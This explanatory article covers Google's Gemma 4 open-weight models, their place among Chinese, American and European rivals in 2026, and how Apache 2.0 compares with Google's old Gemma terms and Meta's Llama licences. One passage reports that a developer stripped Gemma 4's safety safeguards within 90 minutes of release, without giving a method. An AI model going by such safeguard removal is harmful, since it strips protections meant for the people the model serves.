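# Gemma 4 and the competition among open-weight AI models in 2026

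## Gemma 4 and the open-weight models available in April 2026

Gemma 4 is a family of AI language models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google released the first four on 2 April 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. It released them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and changes with few conditions. Google's better-known Gemini models mostly stay on Google's computers, and customers send them requests over the internet.

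By the time Google released Gemma 4, Chinese companies, above all Alibaba with its Qwen models, had taken the lead in open models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and OpenAI had started to release some of its own. Commentators have since disagreed about which of these rivals Gemma 4 threatened and what Google gains by giving it away.

### What open weights are

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller program that calculates with them. Training sets the numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A model is closed when the company keeps the file and sells access to the answers. A shop that builds a customer chatbot on a closed Gemini model sends every customer's question to Google. Gemma 4 is open-weight, so the shop could instead copy the file to its own computer and run the chatbot there without an internet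 connection.

Openness is a matter of degree. The OECD points out that a developer can open or restrict a model's data, weights and code separately, so one model may come with its weights but very little documentation. Gemma 4 falls somewhere in the middle. Google publishes the weights and a technical report, but describes the training data (web documents, code, images and audio, up to January 2025) too broadly for anyone to rebuild the model. This is why the model is described as having "open weights", although journalists often write "open source".

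Release is also irreversible, which the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats as both a benefit and a danger. Users get a model that the provider can never change or switch off, but the provider can no longer watch for misuse, withdraw the model, or stop people from removing its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that a little further training can remove them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told the Financial Times that he had stripped Gemma 4's within 90 minutes of its release.

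People can also use an open model through a hosting service, without downloading it. Google hosts the two larger launch models on its AI Studio site, and *Gemma 4* (2026), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists outside companies that also host them, such as Novita and Parasail. A customer who dislikes one host's prices can switch to another and keep the same model, which is impossible when only the owner has the file.

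### Parameters, tokens and other terms

A model's size is its number of parameters, usually given in billions (B). Models with more parameters typically give better answers but need more powerful hardware, as Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models* explains. The largest Gemma 4 model has 30.7 billion parameters, hence its name, 31B.

That model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every piece of text it processes. A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) uses only some of them. According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, 26B-A4B contains 128 sub-networks, or "experts", and uses eight of them for each piece of text, plus one that is always on. About 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are therefore active at any moment, which is what "A4B" refers to. It runs almost as fast as a 4B model but needs more memory, because all the experts have to be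 loaded even though only a few are used at a time.

These pieces of text, called tokens, are often words or parts of words. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says the model splits numbers into single digits, so "2026" takes up four tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. In one of the Gemma Team's tests, the model is given a grammar book of roughly 256,000 tokens and asked to translate to and from the language it describes. The whole book fits in the 31B model's context window, but only half of it fits in the smallest models'.

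Quantization rounds each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Gemma 4 normally uses 16 bits per parameter. Google estimates that the smallest model needs 11.4 gigabytes of memory in that format and 2.9 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding also reduces accuracy somewhat. To limit the loss, Google also publishes versions that it trained with the rounding simulated, so that training could compensate for it.

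Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a particular use, and the result is called a derivative. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, cites BgGPT, a Bulgarian-first model that INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, made by fine-tuning a Gemma model. Fine-tuning a closed model requires the owner's cooperation.

### What Google released

Four models came out on 2 April and a fifth on 3 June.

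| Model | Release | Type | Inputs | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 April 2026 | Dense | Text, images, video, audio | 128K tokens |
| E4B | 2 April 2026 | Dense | Text, images, video, audio | 128K tokens |
| 26B-A4B | 2 April 2026 | Mixture of experts | Text, images, video | 256K tokens |
| 31B | 2 April 2026 | Dense | Text, images, video | 256K tokens |
| 12B | 3 June 2026 | Dense | Text, images, video, audio | 256K tokens |

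All Gemma 4 models produce only text. They process video as a series of still frames, at one frame per second for up to a minute, and 26B-A4B and 31B cannot process the soundtrack. Google DeepMind sets a 30-second limit on audio for the models that accept it.

Google designed E2B and E4B for phones and small devices such as the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The "E" stands for "effective", because a large share of their parameters sits in lookup tables that add little computation. The two bigger launch models are for laptops and workstations. Each size comes in a pre-trained form, which continues whatever text it receives and suits developers who plan to train it further, and an instruction-tuned form, which answers questions and follows requests.

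Gemma 4 has a thinking mode, which the previous generation, Gemma 3, lacked. When the mode is on, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can turn the mode off. Google also trained the new models to call other software. In an example from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, a user wants a train ticket to Rome, and the model writes a structured request to search for trains from Athens, for the surrounding software to carry out. Programs that chain many such calls are called agents, and Google's launch post mentions them repeatedly.

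Gemma 4 12B, released in June, filled the gap between E4B and 26B-A4B. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents it as a model for laptops. The other Gemma 4 models pass images and sound through encoders, separate networks that turn them into a form the language model can use. The 12B model has no encoders and instead cuts images into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and sound into slices of 40 milliseconds, then feeds each patch or slice into the language model through a single simple calculation. For images, this step needs 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million for the encoder in the larger models. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* had passed on a launch-week rumour of a much bigger Gemma 4, a mixture of experts with more than 100 billion parameters, but the next size Google added was the 12B.

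Google says that Gemma 4 comes from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, the closed family it was selling at the time. That description is loose, and the technical report makes only parts of it concrete. For example, Gemma 4 splits text into tokens exactly as Gemini does, and Google used a method from Gemini's training to keep going when some of the chips failed. Gemini also draws on Gemma. E2B and E4B are the basis of Gemini Nano 4, Google's next model for Android phones, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026), so the two families are clearly separate only among the largest models.

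### How the field got there

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) traces the history of open models mostly through Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. Lambert and Brand want more investment in open models and began the project in response to China's lead, so they have a stake in the findings, but their counts come from the platforms' own data. The most useful count here is the share of each month's new derivatives that developers built on each company's models, because people rarely fine-tune a model they do not intend to use.

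In 2023 developers mostly chose between Meta's first two generations of Llama and the early models of Mistral, a Paris start-up. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, were so popular that in December 57% of new derivative models were based on a Mistral model. The company kept publishing open weights, up to Mistral Large 3, but never matched that success. By February 2026 all European models together accounted for 4% of new derivatives.

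Google released the first Gemma models on 21 February 2024. They handled only text and had 2 and 7 billion parameters. Several publications saw them as a response to Meta, as some did with Gemma 4 two years later. Google released them under its own licence. Jeanine Banks, then head of developer relations, said the terms would prohibit harmful uses, and Fortune (2024) gave this as one reason the company preferred the term "open model". Gemma 2 followed in June 2024. Gemma 3, released in March 2025, accepted images and had up to 27 billion parameters. Neither release did much to change the ranking of open-weight models.

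Meta was ahead for most of 2024. It released Llama 3 in April and the more popular 3.1 versions in July, and in August 44% of new derivatives came from its models. Lambert and Brand credit the models' range of sizes and permissive licence. Crediting the licence is odd, since their own newsletter, Interconnects, has called the Llama licences "horrible".

Then the Chinese companies caught up. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, released in September 2024, started to draw developers away from both Llama and Mistral. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons before it answers, in January 2025. With V3, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote. Alibaba released many models, and its small ones account for most of its downloads, while DeepSeek concentrated on a few very large ones.

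Meta responded with Llama 4 in April 2025, a release that Interconnects called a "fiasco". Alibaba released Qwen 3 the same month. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hosted models, Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The zero slightly overstates the fall, because OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most-used open models each month. The fall probably wasn't all due to Llama 4. Meta's share peaked three months before that model came out, in the month DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek had probably already taken some of Meta's users, and Llama 4 failed to win them back.

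In late July 2025, total downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, in sizes of roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's counterpart to Gemma. Despite a troubled launch, by spring 2026 developers were downloading OpenAI's few open models more often each month than all of Mistral's models combined. This is relevant to Gemma 4 because it means that a latecomer from the United States could still find a large audience after Chinese models had taken the lead in downloads.

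Users had more models to choose from, however. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that two DeepSeek models at first accounted for over half of all open-model use. By the end of the period, no single model had more than a quarter, and newcomers such as MiniMax's M2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and gpt-oss had become heavily used within weeks of release. Derivatives came from a narrower range of models. In February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen 3.5, 69% of new derivatives were based on a Qwen model.

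### The field on launch day

When Llama 3 appeared in 2024, Interconnects recalls, most researchers were still working with Llama 2 and were glad of an update. Gemma 4 had no such opening. Going by the newsletter's list of competitors and by the comparison chart on the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, these were the main models it had to compete with:

- From China: Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba), DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI), GLM-5 (Z.ai) and MiniMax M2.5
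- From the United States: gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron 3 (Nvidia), Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) and Arcee Large (Arcee)
- From France: Mistral Large 3

Several of these are many times larger than any Gemma 4 model. The closest match for the 31B model was the 27B version of Qwen 3.5, which Interconnects considered the leader in that size class. Meta is missing from the list. Its Llama 4 was a year old by then, and neither Google nor Interconnects thought it worth including. Meta released its next model six days later but kept the weights private.

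## Four views of what the release means

Reactions to Gemma 4 in April 2026 fell into roughly four views. Google and some of the press presented the release as evidence that Google was now a serious contender in open models. Some commentators saw Gemma as a companion to Gemini, small enough not to take sales from Google's paid models. Some pointed out that Chinese labs still had the strongest open models and had set the licensing terms that Google was now adopting. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued that developers would choose between models like these mainly by ease of use, and hardly at all by small differences in test scores. Many people, including Lambert, held more than one of these views.

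### Google as a serious contender

Google titled its launch post "Byte for byte, the most capable open models". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the Gemma 4 models "the best open models in the world for their respective sizes", according to The Next Web. Both statements are about quality at a given size. Google did not claim to have the best open model overall, and it reported in the launch post that the 31B model ranked third among open models on Arena.

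The qualification hurts Google less than it seems to. Someone with one graphics card cannot use a model that needs several servers, however good its answers are, so the best open model for that person is the best one that fits on the card. Google says that 31B fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that quantized versions run on consumer cards. The Register, a technology news site, said that companies could run or fine-tune the model without spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on servers. Its article also appeared as Daily AI News' *Google battles Chinese open-weights models with Gemma 4*.

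VentureBeat, which covers technology for business readers, argued that Gemma 4 stood out less for any one score than for combining reasoning, image and sound input, the ability to call other software, long context windows and a permissive licence, in sizes suited to everything from phones to cloud servers. A hospital, for example, could transcribe speech on a phone and analyse long documents on a workstation using only Gemma 4 models.

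VentureBeat also argued that Google's models had been good enough for some time but their licence had held them back. It wrote that for two years many companies had chosen Mistral or Qwen instead, because lawyers had to review Gemma's custom terms and Google could change them at will. If so, the switch to Apache 2.0 may have helped Google's position more than any gain in scores. VentureBeat gave no figures for how many companies had turned Gemma down, but others also treated the licence as the main news. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called the change "a huge milestone", though his company hosts open models and benefits when more people use them.

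Some of Google's other claims are shakier. The launch post says that Gemma 4 "outcompetes models 20x its size", but the evidence is Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes. Latent Space's newsletter AINews passed on warnings that companies can game such rankings. The post also promises "frontier-level capabilities", which would put Gemma 4 alongside the best models of any kind. Arena ranked 31B 27th when it included closed models, which is impressive for a model that fits on one chip but short of the frontier.

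### Which rivals the press had in mind

Journalists disagreed about which companies Google was competing with. The idea that Gemma competes with Meta and Mistral dates from its first release in February 2024, when Fortune named both companies as the competition. Two years later, journalists no longer grouped the two together as Gemma's rivals.

The coverage still mentioned Mistral, usually alongside Alibaba. VentureBeat wrote that firms had turned to the two companies to avoid Gemma's licence. HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs* reported Google's claim that the two larger Gemma 4 models could outperform Mistral Large 3, gpt-oss-120b and the 122B version of Qwen 3.5.

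Meta had become a less obvious rival, and VentureBeat's article does not mention it. AlgeriaTech, a regional technology site, reported that 31B outscored Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 109 billion parameters, on reasoning tests. But Llama 4 had lost prominence by then, so beating it was not much of a challenge to Meta.

The Register's "Google battles Chinese open-weights models with Gemma 4" describes an "onslaught" of models from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, and presents Gemma 4 as a "domestic alternative" for American companies. Ríos (2026), in *Google has released Gemma 4*, is pleased that open-source developers have something to celebrate "that isn't Chinese". Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemma 4 open-source LLM family* likewise presents the release in the context of the United States' lag behind China in open models.

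The Chinese framing fits the facts better. Google's description of its comparison chart lists eight rival models, of which six are Chinese, one is from Mistral and one is from OpenAI. However, one of the reasons The Register gave for preferring an American model is poor. It said that Gemma 4 would not "hoover up" a company's confidential data to train future models, but a Qwen model running on the company's own computers would not send Alibaba any data either. The concern applies only to companies that use a Chinese lab's online service, and they could avoid it by downloading the weights. A company might still avoid Chinese models for other reasons, such as objections from customers or regulators.

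### Gemma as a complement to Gemini

Google wrote in the launch post that the Gemma 4 models "complement our Gemini models". Economists call two products complements when wider use of one increases demand for the other, as with printers and ink, and substitutes when people buy one instead of the other. Google may have meant only that the two families go well together, but the economic meaning more clearly explains why a company would give one of them away.

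A developer might download 26B-A4B and build a prototype on a laptop, which earns Google nothing. If the product then attracts more users than the laptop can handle, the launch post suggests running the same model on rented machines in Google Cloud, which it says "removes all compute ceilings." VentureBeat noted that one of Google's cloud services shuts the machines down when nobody is using the model, so even a small project can afford to start there. If some requests are too hard for Gemma, the developer can send those to Gemini and pay for each one. Developers could also take the model to another cloud company, so Google is betting that enough of them will stay.

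Phones offer Google a second route. It invited Android developers to build on E2B and E4B immediately, and said their work would be compatible with Gemini Nano 4 later. Apps would then already be available when the new phones went on sale.

The industry analyst Holger Mueller described the strategy similarly in SiliconANGLE's *Google’s new Gemma 4 models bring complex reasoning skills to low-power devices* (2026). He said Google was building its lead with open models as well as with Gemini, and that the open models would help it gather a community of developers. In a second post on launch day, Google called open technology "good for our company" as well as for users and the world. It cited Android as one of its precedents. Google gives Android to phone makers, and Android brings users to Google's search engine and app store.

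Customers may want both kinds of model too. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive that companies should keep a portfolio of open models and a handful of proprietary ones. He thought building a complex financial model, for example, would probably still require a proprietary system. CIO Dive cited a survey by the data company Databricks in which more than three-quarters of companies used at least two families of language models. This is weak evidence that customers want both kinds, because a company that used only proprietary models, such as Gemini and Claude, would also count.

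None of this depends on Gemma being small, but The Register's argument does. It observed that a 31B model was not at risk of "cannibalizing" Google's larger proprietary models, meaning that it would not take their sales. The Register did not say that Google had chosen the size for that reason. Some Reddit users suspected that it had, after a mention of a 124B model disappeared from a launch-day post by Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

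A more innocent explanation for the sizes is that a 124B model would be too big for most of the phones, laptops and workstations that Google had in mind. The four launch sizes fit either explanation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page calls the whole family "lightweight", but this doesn't help decide between the explanations, because a company would describe small models that way whatever its reasons for making them.

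Small models also keep improving. VentureBeat remarked that Gemma 4 31B's scores would have been "frontier-class" for a proprietary model not long before. A shop that wants to sort its customers' emails doesn't need the best model, and once Gemma can do the job, the shop has no reason to pay for even the cheapest Gemini. Keeping Gemma small therefore protects Gemini only as long as Gemini stays well ahead on work that customers will pay for.

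### The Chinese labs still in front

The case for the Chinese labs begins with their largest models. Google had released no open model above 31B parameters, while Z.ai and Moonshot AI offered models many times that size. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored slightly above Google's best model on the company's own chart. The Register wrote that many Chinese open models now rivalled OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, which companies had to pay to use.

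Some users care more about the quality of a model's answers than about its size. Interconnects gives the example of Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool and trained its Composer 2 model on top of Kimi K2.5. A company like Cursor has the servers to run a large model and needs one that can handle complicated programming, so it would not have chosen Gemma just for being the best model at 31B. AINews, on the other hand, called Gemma 4 31B level with the two Chinese models, and on Arena it nearly was. But Arena ranks models by votes, and models with similar rankings there may not be similarly good at difficult tasks.

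The second part of the case is about licences. Lambert wrote that labs, mostly Chinese ones, had made permissive licences the standard for strong open models over the previous one to two years, and that American companies were now following. Google instead attributed its licence change to feedback from developers. Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License* quotes an Ars Technica report that also attributes the change to developers' frustration.

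Both accounts are probably right. Developers had long complained about Gemma's terms, but complaints carry more weight when developers can download Qwen instead. Chinese labs don't deserve all the credit, though. VentureBeat pointed out that Mistral and the American start-up Arcee were also using Apache 2.0.

Alibaba also benefits from habit. Lambert said that engineers across the industry had become comfortable with Qwen, and that researchers had designed many methods and datasets to work with it. A team that switches to Gemma has to test these again. Lambert thought a company would need patience to bring any other model family to the same position, and doubted that many companies had it.

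Alibaba seemed to be retreating from open models just as Google was advancing. VentureBeat noted that Alibaba had not fully opened its latest models, Qwen3.5 Omni and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Dekate overstated the change in telling CIO Dive that Alibaba had made the Qwen family proprietary earlier in the year. Qwen's developers were planning to release smaller versions of 3.6 openly, according to a discussion that AINews summarised on launch day. If they did, Alibaba would be selling its strongest model and giving away smaller ones, which is what some people suspected Google of doing.

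Dekate's underlying advice, to ask whether an open model would stay open, also applies to Google. The Register told companies they could now use Gemma without fear of Google "pulling the rug out from under them". They can rely on the Gemma 4 files they have already downloaded, but nothing obliges Google to release a Gemma 5, and a company that builds products on Gemma will eventually want one.

### Lambert's case for ease of use

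Lambert's launch-week article in Interconnects lists five things he would look at before investing in a new open model:

1. Performance for its size: how the model does on the benchmarks, or standard tests, that matter to the user, and how it compares with models of similar size.
2. Country of origin: some businesses care a great deal about whether a model comes from China.
3. Licence: if lawyers have to approve a model, mid-sized and large companies will adopt it more slowly.
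4. Tooling: whether the popular programs for running and training models, such as vLLM and Transformers, work properly with this one when it comes out. Many new models are slow or half-broken in them at first.
5. Ease of fine-tuning: how hard it is to adapt the model to a particular use once somebody actually tries.

Anyone can check the first three on the day of release. Tooling takes days or weeks to stabilize. Ease of fine-tuning is even harder to judge, because nobody measures it systematically. Lambert says that engineers know from experience which models are easy to adapt but never write most of that knowledge down.

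Gemma 4 did well on everything that people could check in launch week. Lambert called it strong enough and small enough, with the right licence and from the right country, and expected many companies to adopt it for those reasons. How well the model would work in practice was still uncertain, so he thought that ease of use would decide its success and that a 5 to 10% change in its benchmark scores "wouldn't matter at all".

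His experience with Qwen 3.5 illustrates his point. The model scored well, but it has an unusual design that mixes two ways of processing text. Six weeks after its release, the open-source tools for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, were only starting to work well with it. In the meantime, Qwen's scores were of little use to researchers who wanted to train it that way. Published scores also measure a model before fine-tuning, while a company that plans to fine-tune it cares how good it will be afterwards.

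Lambert was talking about a model that was already good enough, and he did not say that companies would adopt a weak one for convenience. The 5 to 10% is his estimate as an experienced developer, not a measurement. His article also offers a partial counterexample in OpenAI's gpt-oss, which he calls an "overwhelming success" despite problems at launch. Developers will evidently forgive such problems if somebody fixes them.

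Lambert was "cautiously optimistic" about Gemma 4 because earlier versions had tooling problems and performed worse than rivals after fine-tuning. VentureBeat, by contrast, said Gemma's base models had historically been strong foundations for custom training. Google's examples, such as the Bulgarian BgGPT and a project with Yale on cancer therapy, show that skilled teams can fine-tune Gemma successfully, but not that it is as easy to fine-tune as Qwen. Lambert's judgment deserves more weight because he trains and releases models himself, including one with a design similar to Qwen 3.5's, and VentureBeat gave no evidence for its statement.

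His optimism had some basis. Google announced that well over a dozen tools supported Gemma 4 from the first day, although a tool can support a model and still run it slowly or with errors. The design of the 31B model may also have helped. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thought it was almost unchanged from Gemma 3, apart from its support for inputs other than text, and attributed the improvement to better training. Existing tools should need fewer fixes for such a model than for one with a new design. The smaller models and 26B-A4B contain more unusual parts, and another developer quoted by AINews called Gemma 4 "very much not a standard transformer" (the transformer is the usual design for language models). So the answer to Lambert's question may well differ among the Gemma 4 models.

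### Where the views really part

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from imprecise claims. Hassabis said that Gemma 4 was the best for its size, which can be true even if the largest Chinese models are better. The two claims conflict only where Google and a Chinese lab offer models of about the same size, especially at around 30 billion parameters, where Gemma 4 31B competes with Qwen 3.5 27B. Reddit users who compared the two models' published scores found Qwen ahead in most categories, although some thought Gemma was better at languages.

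If Google is holding Gemma back to protect Gemini, that would help explain why the Chinese labs lead, because Google would be leaving the market for large open models to them. Mueller saw no conflict between wanting to lead in open models and wanting to sell Gemini, and at small sizes there may be none. A conflict would arise if Google had a large model that could beat the Chinese ones but would also take customers from Gemini.

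Lambert's argument is compatible with nearly everything else, and he expected open and closed models to serve different markets in any case. But it weakens Google's presentation of the release, which led with Arena rankings. By his argument, Alibaba benefits because engineers already know Qwen, but Google could win some of them over with a model that works properly from the start, even if it doesn't beat Qwen on any test.

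That leaves six questions on which the views lead to different expectations:

- Does Apache 2.0 give Google an advantage, or does it only bring Google level with Qwen and Mistral? VentureBeat's argument implies that companies wanted Gemma 3 and could not accept its terms. If they had other reasons for staying away, the new licence will change little.
- Is there enough demand for models that fit on one chip or a phone? "Byte for byte" is a strong claim if most users have limited hardware. It matters much less if they rent access to open models online, because the hosting company then has to worry about the hardware.
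- Is Gemma 4 better than other models of its size, and how far behind the largest ones is it? Hassabis's statement depends on the first answer. The second determines whether a company like Cursor could ever choose Gemma over Kimi.
- Do Google's rivals keep releasing their best models? Google could become the leading open developer without improving at all if Meta and Alibaba keep theirs private. If the Chinese labs go on releasing large models, Google will have to do the same or concede that part of the field.
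- Do developers build on Gemma 4, or do they download it, try it and go back to Qwen? Lambert's view predicts that this will depend on tooling and fine-tuning. If developers simply follow the benchmark rankings from one release to the next, he is wrong.
- Does Google keep Gemma small to protect Gemini, or because small models are what phones and laptops can run? The sizes released in April fit both explanations. A large open Gemma, good enough to replace a Gemini model that customers pay for, would count strongly against the first.

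## What each licence allows

Google's switch to Apache 2.0 matters most to companies that redistribute Gemma, sell access to it, or want it for work that Google used to prohibit. Someone who runs the model on a laptop to summarise documents gains little, because the old terms already allowed that free of charge. The new licence is as permissive as those of the main models from Alibaba and Mistral, and considerably more permissive than that of Meta's Llama 4.

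A blog post from launch week, *Gemma 4's Real Upgrade Isn't the Benchmarks. It's the License* (2026), complained of a "license tax" on every earlier version of Gemma. The earlier licences did create extra work for some users, mostly for their lawyers.

### The old Gemma terms

Gemma 3 and its predecessors came with Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, a contract that binds anyone who uses the models. The contract incorporates Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. Much of what the policy prohibits is illegal anyway, such as fraud and malware, but it also prohibits things that are often lawful, including pornography and content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people".

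One entry concerns automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being, in fields such as finance, employment and housing. Google placed it in a list of content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so it is unclear whether honest automated decisions count. A bank that wanted to use Gemma 3 to sort loan applications would have needed a lawyer's opinion on the entry, which would have been hard to give.

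Google can update the prohibited-use policy by itself, but the main agreement has no clause that lets Google rewrite it for people who have already accepted it. VentureBeat presumably had the policy in mind when it overstated Google's power by writing that the company could change Gemma's terms at will. The version of the policy that circulated with Gemma 3 still bore the date of the first Gemma release, 21 February 2024, so Google had apparently never updated it. A cautious lawyer would still object, because a company could build a product around a permitted use that Google prohibits a year later.

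The terms also follow the model from one user to the next. Anyone who distributes Gemma, or a model made from it, has to:

- write Google's use restrictions into their own agreement with the recipient, as an enforceable provision, and point them out
- give the recipient a copy of Google's terms
- mark any files they have changed
- include a short notice file, unless they only offer the model as an online service

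Google defines distribution broadly enough to include making Gemma's functionality available through a website. Read literally, the terms would require a shop that runs a customer chatbot on its own computer to include Google's restrictions in its conditions of use and give the chatbot's users a copy of Google's agreement, even if they only wanted to ask about a delivery. Many small companies probably never noticed these requirements, though a large company's lawyers would have.

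Google also reserved the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. In practice, it could cut off copies running on its own cloud or sue in California, but it cannot disable a copy on somebody else's computer. If a company breaks the terms, Google may also end the agreement, and the company must then delete every copy of Gemma and any model it has made from it.

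The hardest clause to interpret concerns models trained on Gemma's output. Google claims no rights in the output itself, but another model counts as a derivative of Gemma if somebody made it by transferring patterns from that output "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The definition expressly includes training on synthetic data.

Suppose a start-up has Gemma 3 write 50,000 imaginary customer complaints and uses them to train a tiny model that sorts real complaints by topic. On a narrow reading, Google's terms don't cover the tiny model, because the start-up wasn't trying to make another Gemma. On a broad reading they do, because the model sorts complaints much as Gemma would and was trained by a method that the definition names. The start-up would then have to attach Google's rules to a model that contains none of Gemma's weights. The narrow reading fits the wording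 better, since the phrase about purpose would otherwise have no effect. But a company that wanted certainty could generate the complaints with a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 instead.

### What Apache 2.0 changed

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, published Apache 2.0 in 2004 for ordinary software. The licence doesn't list prohibited uses or require people who share the software to restrict how others use it. People who use Gemma 4 must still obey the law, but they now answer only to courts and regulators, and not also to Google. Weidmann did not break the licence when he stripped Gemma 4's safeguards, whereas Google's old policy prohibited attempts to get round safety filters.

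Apache 2.0 lets users copy, change, publish and sell the model. It also grants them a licence to any Google patent they would necessarily infringe by using the model as Google released it. The old terms did not mention patents and reserved to Google every right they did not expressly grant. Some companies may value the patent licence because Google holds a patent on the transformer. The licence covers only Gemma 4, not other models with a similar design.

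Apache 2.0 places few conditions on the use of Gemma 4. Anyone who distributes a copy of the model must include the licence, mark changed files and keep the existing notices. These conditions don't apply to a company that hosts Gemma 4 and sells access over the internet, because it doesn't distribute copies. A company that fine-tunes the model can sell the result under its own licence, even a restrictive one. Apache 2.0 has no clause on models trained on Gemma 4's answers, and even if such a model did count as a derivative, its maker could choose the terms for it.

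Hugging Face user namton1727 pointed out in *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File* that the E4B download was labelled Apache 2.0 but did not include a copy of the licence. The label makes Google's intention clear, but the missing file is a nuisance for companies that check for one before they redistribute a model.

Gemma 4's licence has one penalty clause. A company that sues anyone claiming that Gemma 4 infringes its patents loses its own patent permission for the model on the day it files, but keeps its copyright permission. The clause deters companies with large patent portfolios and is unlikely to affect anyone else.

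Neither licence lets people use Google's trademarks as they please. A start-up may say that it built its product on Gemma 4, but it may not call the product "Google Support Assistant".

Both permissions are perpetual and, apart from the patent-suit clause, irrevocable. Anyone who has Gemma 4 could go on giving it to others even if Google took its own copies down.

Neither licence protects users against claims by third parties. If a newspaper sues a company because Gemma 4 reproduced one of the newspaper's articles, Google does not have to help the company.

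Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, because a training run produces the numbers and no person writes them. The question matters more for custom terms, such as Google's old ones, than for Apache 2.0, which gives Gemma 4's users permission either way. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, Google could enforce the old terms only as a contract, against people who had accepted them. The requirement that each user bind the next one to the terms would then be important to Google.

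### Where the old terms still apply

Google edited the *Gemma Terms of Use* on 1 April 2026, the day before the launch, to send Gemma 4 users to a separate licence. It left the rest of the previous version, from March 2025, unchanged. Gemma 3, earlier models and any models fine-tuned from them therefore remain under the old terms. A company that has customised Gemma 3 and wants to release the result under Apache 2.0 has to repeat the work on Gemma 4.

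Apache 2.0 also covers only the model files. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a post on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked which projects were allowed when using Gemma 4 through Google's AI Studio. Someone replied that Google's general terms of service and prohibited-use policy apply there, because the model runs on Google's computers. Those rules no longer apply if a developer moves the same project to a downloaded copy.

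Other companies add their own terms. Nvidia offers a related model, DiffusionGemma, on a trial service. The model's page lists Nvidia's trial terms and model licence, Apache 2.0 and both old Gemma documents, so a company would again need its lawyers to review the terms.

### Meta's licences from Llama 4 to Muse

Meta has changed its conditions from one model to the next. The best-known condition, in the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), requires a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse. The clause dates from Llama 2. Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals and found it ironic given Mark Zuckerberg's praise of open source that week.

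The test applies only once per version. A company with 600 million users in April 2025 may use Llama 4 however large it grows afterwards. It would face a new test for a later Llama, as companies did with Llama 3.2, when Meta kept the same user threshold but set a new date.

Few companies have 700 million users, so the other conditions affect far more people. Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product containing it, must display "Built with Llama". If they use Llama 4 or its output to improve another AI model and distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". This naming condition is broader than Google's old clause on output because it applies whatever the purpose of the training. However, it requires only a name, while Google's clause imposed a set of restrictions.

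Meta's clause on lawsuits is harsher than the one in Apache 2.0 because it covers all intellectual property and a company that sues loses the whole licence. A newspaper that used Llama 4 and then sued Meta, claiming that the model infringed its copyright, would have to stop using the model on the day it filed. It could sue Google for copyright infringement and keep using Gemma 4. Users of Llama 4 must also cover Meta's costs if their use of the model leads a third party to make a claim against Meta.

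Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* resembles Google's old list of banned uses but adds military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery. It also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which accept more than text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. Meta had said in 2024 that European regulation was too unpredictable for it to offer such models. Both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released accept images, so these people and companies have no right to download either, though they may use finished products that others have built on them.

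Meta dropped all of these terms for Muse Glimmer, a 30B model it released in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) and Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) both give the licence as Apache 2.0. A European company can therefore use Muse Glimmer to read images, which Llama 4's licence did not allow.

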